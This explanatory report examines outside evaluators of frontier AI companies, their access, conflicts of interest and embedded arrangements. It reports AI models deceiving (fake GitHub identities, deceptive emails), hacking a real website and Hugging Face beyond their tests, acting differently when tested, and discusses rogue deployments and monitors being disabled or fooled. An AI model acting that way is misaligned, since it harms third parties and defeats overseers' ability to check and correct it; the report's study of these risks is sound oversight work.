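# Independent evaluators at AI companies: access, conflicts of interest and the use of internal reporting channels

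## What outside evaluators do and why their independence matters

Frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for dangerous abilities before release. Since 2023 several have also let outsiders do some of the testing. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. Its staff might check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the company's monitoring would catch a model working against its instructions. Until recently evaluators worked remotely, using only what the company chose to send them. Since the autumn of 2026 a few have placed staff, known as embedded evaluators, inside the companies with access to internal systems and people.

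Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Their independence matters because readers cannot see that material and have to trust the evaluator's account of it, which is less reliable if the evaluator has a reason to go easy on the company.

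### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One common kind is the capture-the-flag task, described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the British government's AI Security Institute. The testers set up a target computer system and hide a "flag" in it, usually a short string of text, for the model to find. They give the model scaffolding, meaning software tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling, so that it can run commands and recover from its mistakes over many steps. If the model finds the flag, a program can record the success without a person judging the attempt, and the testers can compare the score with those of human experts or earlier models.

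A failure is harder to interpret. A model that misses the flag may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it poor tools or a clumsy prompt, or its safety training may have led it to refuse. Evaluators therefore work hard on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They rewrite prompts, improve the scaffolding, bypass safeguards, or fine-tune the model by training it a little further on similar tasks. Even so, staff at the AI Security Institute wrote that they were a long way from being able to claim they could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. So if an evaluator with shallow access reports in good faith that it found nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

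The time a company allows also limits which tests an evaluator can run. The Institute sorts its tests into tiers, and a worrying result in a less intensive tier triggers a more intensive one. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Manual work on a specific model takes another week or two. Full red teaming, in which domain experts probe the model at length, can take several weeks, as can studies that compare people working with the model against people who have only internet search. A company that gives an evaluator ten days before a launch in effect rules out full red teaming and the comparison studies.

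### How evaluating differs from auditing and from government testing

An auditor checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives a formal conclusion, while an evaluator reports its findings and need not give a pass or fail. Journalists and company executives often use the two words interchangeably, which is misleading because an audit needs a standard and this field barely has one. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observed that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. The AI Security Institute had already acknowledged the same limit in its own work, judging the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. If a company presents a published evaluation without alarming results as proof that its model is safe, it is therefore claiming more than the evaluator did.

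Government testers do much the same technical work as private ones. They can add knowledge of national security threats that private groups lack, and their salaries do not come from the companies they test. But they still depend on those companies' cooperation for access. The AI Security Institute, for example, works with companies to test models before release.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It relies mainly on donations and refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they let it use their models extensively for free. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Transluce, a research lab that studies how models behave, are also non-profits.

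Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend), is the evaluator that readers most often misclassify. Older descriptions list it as a non-profit because it used to operate under a charity's fiscal sponsorship. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving that sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has raised venture capital and is building tools to monitor AI coding agents, which it intends to sell first to the companies most advanced in developing or using agents. To protect its purpose, it reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

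Goodfire and Accenture also belong on the list. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and appears alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Accenture, a large consulting firm, helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work that Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

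The best-known government evaluator is the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The types of evaluator overlap, since the Institute is also one of METR's funders. An evaluator's legal form is a reasonable first thing to check, but it isn't enough to establish independence, because a non-profit can depend on an AI company for access and computing, and a firm can depend on one for fees.

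### From informal pilots to work inside the company

In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The team could not fine-tune the model and did not see the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context and better problem-solving, both relevant to the abilities being tested. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of that year. Many people in AI safety got the impression from this work that METR had a standing role as a check on the companies.

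In May 2024, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (Barnes, 2024) that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything, and that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude audited. The work consisted of "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or of research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and at that point it had no formal arrangement with any company guaranteeing future access.

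Public statements that spring suggested that companies across the industry gave outside evaluators little access to models before release. METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. In the only recent case on the public record, Google DeepMind shared an unreleased model with a specialist evaluator, apparently the UK institute. The testers received a version with its safety training in place and could not fine-tune it. OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing comparable under way. Companies mostly reported external red teaming, in which individual experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour. This is useful but much less extensive than running a set of tests that a specialist team has spent thousands of hours building.

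Even when specialists took part, they could start late. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo Research examined that model in 2024, after OpenAI had released its text version. OpenAI has since written that, starting with GPT-4, it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before deployment. The GPT-4o case suggests that this practice was less continuous than OpenAI's statement implies.

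In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that for its o3 model in 2025 it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that outside assessors had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Evaluators also began to examine companies as well as their models. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and a later one in March 2026. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned another Anthropic report, included five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen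 questions.

The broadest exercise so far produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers). Three years earlier, METR's predecessor did not have access to the finished GPT-4.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testing still comes too late and covers too little. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally, well before release, and much of the risk lies in the controls around a model, which tests of the model alone will not reveal. Apollo adds that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo sells services in this area, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but others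 have found evidence for the last point. Krywko describes tests in which Transluce changed only who the model believed it was talking to, and models gave somewhat more cautious answers to supposed employees of AI labs, though the effects were small on average. Arguments like these motivated the pledges company leaders made in September 2026 to bring evaluators inside, and the agreements that followed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

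### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

Anyone who sets up an outside evaluation, or has to decide how much to trust its results, should ask whether the company can end the arrangement, who benefits from a mild finding, and where the evaluator's employees can take serious concerns.

An evaluator works with the company's models, documents and staff, and the company can withdraw access to them unless a contract or law provides otherwise. This can happen without a public dispute. METR apparently went a year without special access because two pilots ended and no new ones began. The current arrangements inside OpenAI are deliberately short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six. Short terms make sense in a pilot,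 when neither side knows what will work. But an evaluator that hopes for a renewal has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and a company that dislikes a report can let the agreement expire rather than terminate it. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which at least makes it harder to reduce access unnoticed.

A mild finding nearly always benefits the company, so the question is whether it also benefits the evaluator. Fees are the obvious way it might. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself had said pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A paid contractor seems unlikely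 to meet that standard unless the fees are too small to matter to it. Free computing, future product sales and the prospect of a job at the company can also give an evaluator a reason to report mild findings.

Ordinary friendliness can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents with nobody to explain them are as useless as none. Both points seem right, but they conflict, because the closeness that lets an evaluator understand a company may also soften its judgement. Bias can also run the other way, since an evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe may gain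 from an alarming result. Still, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is right to single out the danger that a badly built assessment system will protect AI companies more than people, since the companies control access and, in some cases, pay the evaluators.

Suppose an outside evaluator sends an employee to a company to study how it trains a model, and the employee finds logs showing that someone had switched off a safety monitor that the company publicly relies on. This is outside the agreed scope of the study, and it may be urgent. The company's own staff could use an internal channel for reporting wrongdoing, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a contact on the board. Companies usually design these channels for employees, with a policy that states what staff should report and to whom, and that they will not be dismissed or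 demoted for it.

A company's promise not to retaliate is of little use to an evaluator it does not employ. The company cannot dismiss her, but it can revoke her badge, decline to renew her employer's agreement or complain to her managers, who may have their own reasons to stay on good terms with it. Retaliation then affects her whole organisation, and her colleagues may lose their access because of what she reported. She may not even know whether the company's hotline is open to her. Reporting outside the company is no simpler, since she has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and whether whistleblower statutes protect her often depends on who employs her.

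The same gap affects company staff who want to confide in an evaluator. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's embedded team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they have learned informally. This arrangement may work well enough for routine questions, but an employee worried about the company's own conduct is unlikely to raise it if the company must be involved first.

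## Agreeing on access that the company can end

An outside evaluation begins with an access agreement, a contract that sets out what the evaluator may see and for how long, what it must keep confidential, and on what terms the access ends. Public descriptions of the access granted are often too brief to be useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), for example, lists the UK AI Security Institute's access as "an early snapshot" and Apollo Research's as a "pre-deployment snapshot". Readers can't tell from either entry whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model or read its reasoning.

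*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses more exact terms, separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it. A company can grant each in different amounts.

### What each step of access adds

An evaluator with only the public interface uses the released product much as a customer does, so any danger it finds has already reached the public. It can find some faults, but the product's safety filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests may stop the evaluator from collecting enough results for statistically sound conclusions.

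A company can do better by sharing the model before release and switching off its safety filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. It can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If this version fails to plan a cyberattack, refusal is an unlikely explanation. But the evaluator learns only from the prompts it thinks of trying, which are a tiny share of the possible ones. Charnock and colleagues note that such tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

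If the company also shows the model's raw chain of thought, the evaluator may find passages in which the model notes that it is probably being tested, or plans to underperform. But written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring this reasoning was likely to work on hard tasks, because the most advanced models in early 2026 relied on reasoning in words to do them. On easy tasks, a model has less need to write out its reasoning.

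The next step lets the evaluator fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Fine-tuning on harmful tasks can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do for an attacker. If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, however, the evaluator may only have chosen the wrong training examples. Seeing the probabilities saves time. If a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 10% of the time, an evaluator who asks it 100 times will typically get an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the truth, and needs 400 attempts to halve that error. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 10% directly.

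Access to model internals lets evaluators see, and sometimes change, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the internal state to expose behaviour that no prompt had revealed. This is the most promising way to catch a model that hides its abilities, but the evidence for it comes from openly available models. Charnock and colleagues found no case up to January 2026 in which an outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. That may have changed since Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, began working inside OpenAI.

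An evaluator cannot learn from any of these steps whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model, or what its staff do when an alarm goes off. To find out, the evaluator needs access to documents and staff. Internal test reports can show, for instance, that a company published only the results it got with safeguards switched on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges, on behalf of the developers that belong to this industry body, that documents describe how a company intended a system to work and that practice may differ. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring software from inside needed modest effort to disable or fool existing monitors. METR also concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Both findings would have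 been hard to reach from a written description of the software.

Charnock and colleagues group the forms of access into three levels, each including everything in the level before it. The levels cover documents but have no separate category for conversations with staff.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompts and answers, versions without safeguards, chain of thought | System prompt, outline of training data, company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
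| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Tool settings, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Full model internals, direct access to the safety filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

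The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Actual periods have been much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so both evaluations fall below the lowest level on time alone. A short period also makes other access less useful, since an evaluator with five working days can't read a large file of internal reports. Access to word probabilities can make up for some lost time because the evaluator needs fewer attempts, but more documents won't reveal a backdoor that shows up only in the model's internals.

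An agreement should list the functions and documents that the evaluator will get, rather than rely on the name of an access level. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, borrows the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2. Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A company could therefore promise "AL1 access" in good faith and still withhold the model's reasoning.

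### What companies and evaluators each want to keep private

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. Researchers have shown that a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies also fear that evaluators will reveal trade secrets in what they write. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish. But secrecy can also serve purposes that have little to do with security. A company may keep its training data private to make copyright claims harder to bring.

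Tests can go wrong at the evaluator's end too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 19 actions by models under test at the AI Security Institute, including the use of fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails. The Institute's researchers traced them all to a few connected behaviours. At Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models for cybersecurity risks, models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. OpenAI attributed this to a misconfigured test environment that let the models reach the public internet. Such incidents justify stricter isolation of cyber tests, but they're a poor argument for withholding documents or visible reasoning, which played no part in them.

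Staff time is another obstacle. Somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluator, often in the weeks before a launch, when the relevant people are busiest. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and it advises companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary". This is sensible for security, but it leaves open who decides what is necessary. If the company decides alone, it can narrow the evaluation without refusing a request outright.

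Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. An evaluator can work through a remote interface, so the model never leaves the company's servers. The company can issue accounts that expire, log what the evaluator does, and keep the most sensitive papers in a reading room on site. They argue that such measures put AL2 clearly within reach today. Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they discuss it by code name.

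Evaluators also have confidential material, and the company can usually see it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that an evaluator who tests a model through the company's own interface sends the company every question. If those questions end up in training data, a later model may score well because it was trained on them. Some questions also contain hazardous material, such as details of cyberattacks.

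A company's knowledge of the evaluator's methods can be just as damaging. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test and to weaken their emission controls at all other times. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it would not need software to recognise one.

Some companies offer not to store certain customers' requests, but an evaluator has no clear way to verify that the requests aren't stored. The ARC-AGI team therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from its reasoning test and withheld the fully private set.

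The main objection to such secrecy is that it can make the evaluation worse. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can instead help by giving the evaluator more access to the model and more information about it. The evaluator might still spend time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they consider this acceptable for the sake of independence. They also suggest using a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' material, or special hardware that hides it. The hardware is at an early stage, and one demonstration still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

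A simpler measure that would help immediately is for the company to give every version of a model an arbitrary identification number, so that the evaluator can check that the model it tested is the one the public received. The number need not reveal anything about how the model works.

### How voluntary access creates dependence

The company has more bargaining power than the evaluator when they negotiate access, because it can reject terms it dislikes without consequences. The evaluator needs an agreement to have anything to evaluate.

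*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs. The paper treats a resource as the evaluator's own if the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. A charitable grant meets this condition, but computing credits from a provider meet it only in part. The donations METR receives would therefore count as its own, but the access and free computing it receives from AI companies would not fully count.

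The same researchers examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes, and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its resources were never more than partly independent. This is partly a result of their definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. But the distinction is useful, because contracts often overlook that an evaluator free to choose its methods and wording may still need the company's goodwill to repeat the work. Adan and colleagues note that this dependence puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access.

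An invented example gives a sense of how strong that pressure can be. Suppose an evaluator expects four more rounds of access to a company's models and values each at 1 unit, whether in fees, knowledge or influence. It believes that a harsh report would bring a 30% chance of losing all four rounds, and a mild report a 5% chance. The expected cost of candour is

(0.30 − 0.05) × 4 × 1 = 1 unit,

which is as much as a whole round of access. The percentages are the evaluator's own guesses. The company may have no intention of punishing anybody, but an evaluator that believes in the risk faces the same incentive either way. The sum leaves out what the evaluator gains from candour, such as a reputation for honesty, and this may well be worth more than 1 unit.

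Guaranteeing access for a fixed period reduces the number of rounds at stake. If the agreement secures three of the four rounds whatever the evaluator writes, only the last is at risk, and the evaluator stands to lose 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 units by being candid. This protection weakens as the guaranteed rounds run out. Near the end, the evaluator will be thinking about the next contract, and if that could bring another four rounds, the potential loss returns to 1 unit.

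If other companies also give access, the evaluator loses less from each lost round. An evaluator that could recover 60% of a round's value by working elsewhere would lose only 0.4 units per round, so its loss from candour would be 0.25 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.4 units. This assumes that a harsh report on one company doesn't put off the others. If they see it as a warning of what they might get themselves, the evaluator could lose rounds with them as well, which would increase its loss from candour.

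Requiring companies to announce when they end an evaluator's access could make them less likely to do so soon after a critical report, because the timing would raise awkward questions. If the rule reduced the 30% probability to 15% and left the 5% unchanged, the loss would be 0.10 × 4 × 1 = 0.4 units. The rule would also have to cover failure to renew and cuts in scope, since a company could otherwise use those to end or limit access without an announcement.

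### The Frontier Risk Report and its silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows what an evaluator may concede to get companies to take part in an evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR examined how each was using AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to judge whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

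METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. To assess means, it ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, it collected incidents of deceptive or overreaching behaviour, including some that the companies had reported privately. To assess opportunity, it studied the companies' monitoring. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

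METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor changes in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain reports for approval.

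However, a company could leave the exercise for any reason until it had approved some of its information for inclusion in the report, and METR would not announce that it had left. Because of this option, which METR calls a silent exit, readers can't tell whether another company started and withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the ones that stayed would look better than the industry as a whole. The timing also favoured the companies, because each could still leave while it was agreeing with METR on what the report could disclose.

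METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

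METR nevertheless stands by its claims and conclusions, and stated that, apart from the redactions disclosed in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to those conclusions. This is credible, since the main finding was unflattering to the companies and a careful author might well cut a claim that is both weak and beside the point. But the people who made the concessions also judged that they did not matter, and outsiders cannot compare the private reports with the public one.

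Readers who want to know which company handles the risk worst lose the most, because METR deliberately avoided that comparison. In return, METR got access deep enough to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That was probably a good trade for a pilot, though METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants clearer future standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

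### Documented refusals and withdrawals

Few cases of companies refusing, shortening or withdrawing access are public. The most detailed is a dispute over scope between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Apollo Research announced its four-month pilot on 16 November 2026 and said the team would examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

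Less than three weeks later, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI calls Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

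Apollo's own announcement had mentioned "scoped rules of access", so Apollo and OpenAI may disagree about what they agreed to, and an outsider can't tell who is right without the text of the agreement. Either way, the terms were narrower than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. It is encouraging that Apollo complained in public while it still depended on OpenAI for the rest of the pilot. If Apollo had not had the right to explain the limits of its work, the public might have learned nothing until the final report.

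In another case the pressure came from a government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September 2026. According to a Politico report cited by Kelly, the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back from the Institute until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the Institute. Neither company had confirmed the account when Kelly's article appeared. If it is right, a company's own government may press it to withhold access even when the company wants to honour an access agreement.

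Other examples are less informative about evaluators. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* mentions vetted security researchers outside the US and Europe who suddenly lost a tier of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI called this a technical error. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, cite earlier research that found some major developers gave outsiders almost no access to non-public models. A company that never grants access has none to withdraw, so it is unlikely to appear in any list of disputes.

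There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a company punished an evaluator for a critical report. This is only weakly reassuring, because secrecy would hide many such cases. If a company cancelled METR's access to an unreleased model, METR's confidentiality rules would normally keep even the company's name within a small group of researchers. Even the evaluator may never learn why a company did not renew its agreement.

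## Placing evaluators inside the company

Until the summer of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely on models that were nearly ready for release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. It also gave METR raw chains of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account. Five months later, METR and OpenAI were planning a study of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR would search records of the run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors might have missed.

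### Why testing the finished model came too late

Outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint (the last version saved during training), and only shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the attack in August and found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined it. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

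Apollo gives two examples of what a misaligned model might do while the company is using it internally before release. It could start a rogue deployment inside the company or "poison its successor", which means corrupting the next model.

This argument shows that evaluators need to start earlier, but not that they need to work on site, since a company could send early checkpoints to an outside team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined models in internal use at four companies months before anyone pledged employee-like access. Apollo's other point, that much of the risk lies in the procedures and controls around a model, is a better reason to work on site. An evaluator who finds a gap in the monitoring records can ask the engineer responsible whether it is a fault or a deliberate exception.

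The software around a model also affects what it can do. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, or scaffolding, that turns it into an agent. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Companies may use harnesses internally that they never release.

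Some experiments are also too large to repeat elsewhere. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, before releasing it. The test examined how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by fine-tuning it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure to do this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their recommendations led to changes in the final procedure, but OpenAI still designed and ran the experiment. An evaluator with enough of the company's computing power could run such an experiment itself.

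It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's employees already had employee-level access, and the break-in still happened. An outside team might have noticed something employees overlooked, or pressed harder about something they had noticed. The more dependable benefit is that the public could learn of such an incident from someone other than the company, if the agreement lets the evaluator report it.

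### The pledges of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. The idea of deliberately slowing AI development had by then gained support inside the industry. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. On 12 September, Sam Altman responded to Anthropic by pledging that OpenAI would also embed evaluators, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). NPR reported that Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

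That phrase is vague, since a company's own employees don't all see the same things. Anthropic was somewhat more specific on 18 September, when it said embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum published the same day, is more exact. It calls for evaluators to have the same access to relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Evaluators could also talk candidly and one-to-one with relevant staff. Comparing evaluators with these senior employees is the better test, because anyone who knows what the company's own risk assessors can access can check whether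 the evaluators can access it too.

Companies made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also in September. According to Anthropic, which signed it, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor who works entirely off-site, without employee-like access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges at the end of the month but warned that they might achieve little, because evaluators could lack the necessary access or resources, or their findings could have little effect on development decisions. The last problem would remain even if a company kept its pledge in full, since an evaluator with full access may still have no influence over those decisions.

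### What the two companies agreed

Anthropic's first announcement, on 18 September, concerned Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. The work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

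OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares the three arrangements with the most public detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number unclear; OpenAI must approve them |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
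| Systems and records | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| Company staff | Unclear, though Anthropic's general description of embedding includes speaking directly to employees | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Unclear |
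| Hardware and workspace | Company equipment and office space | Work within OpenAI, which supplies tools and computing | Company devices and temporary office space |
| Questions | Unclear who sets them; METR publishes its own risk assessments | Four claims closely matching those Apollo had published | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Payment | Fee unclear; METR has not accepted funding from AI companies | Unclear | None; OpenAI pays for computing |
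| How it ends | Unclear | After four months; terms for an earlier end unclear | After six weeks; terms for an earlier end unclear |

In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that it also intends to conduct two assessments with METR. One will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, rollouts (records of what the model did during training and tests) and the monitors' records. It will set its own priorities within that run and can change its searches as it learns more. The other will test OpenAI's monitors, and METR and OpenAI have agreed to it only in preliminary terms.

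Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor, debug and align training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but as outside scrutiny of OpenAI it deserves less weight than the other three agreements.

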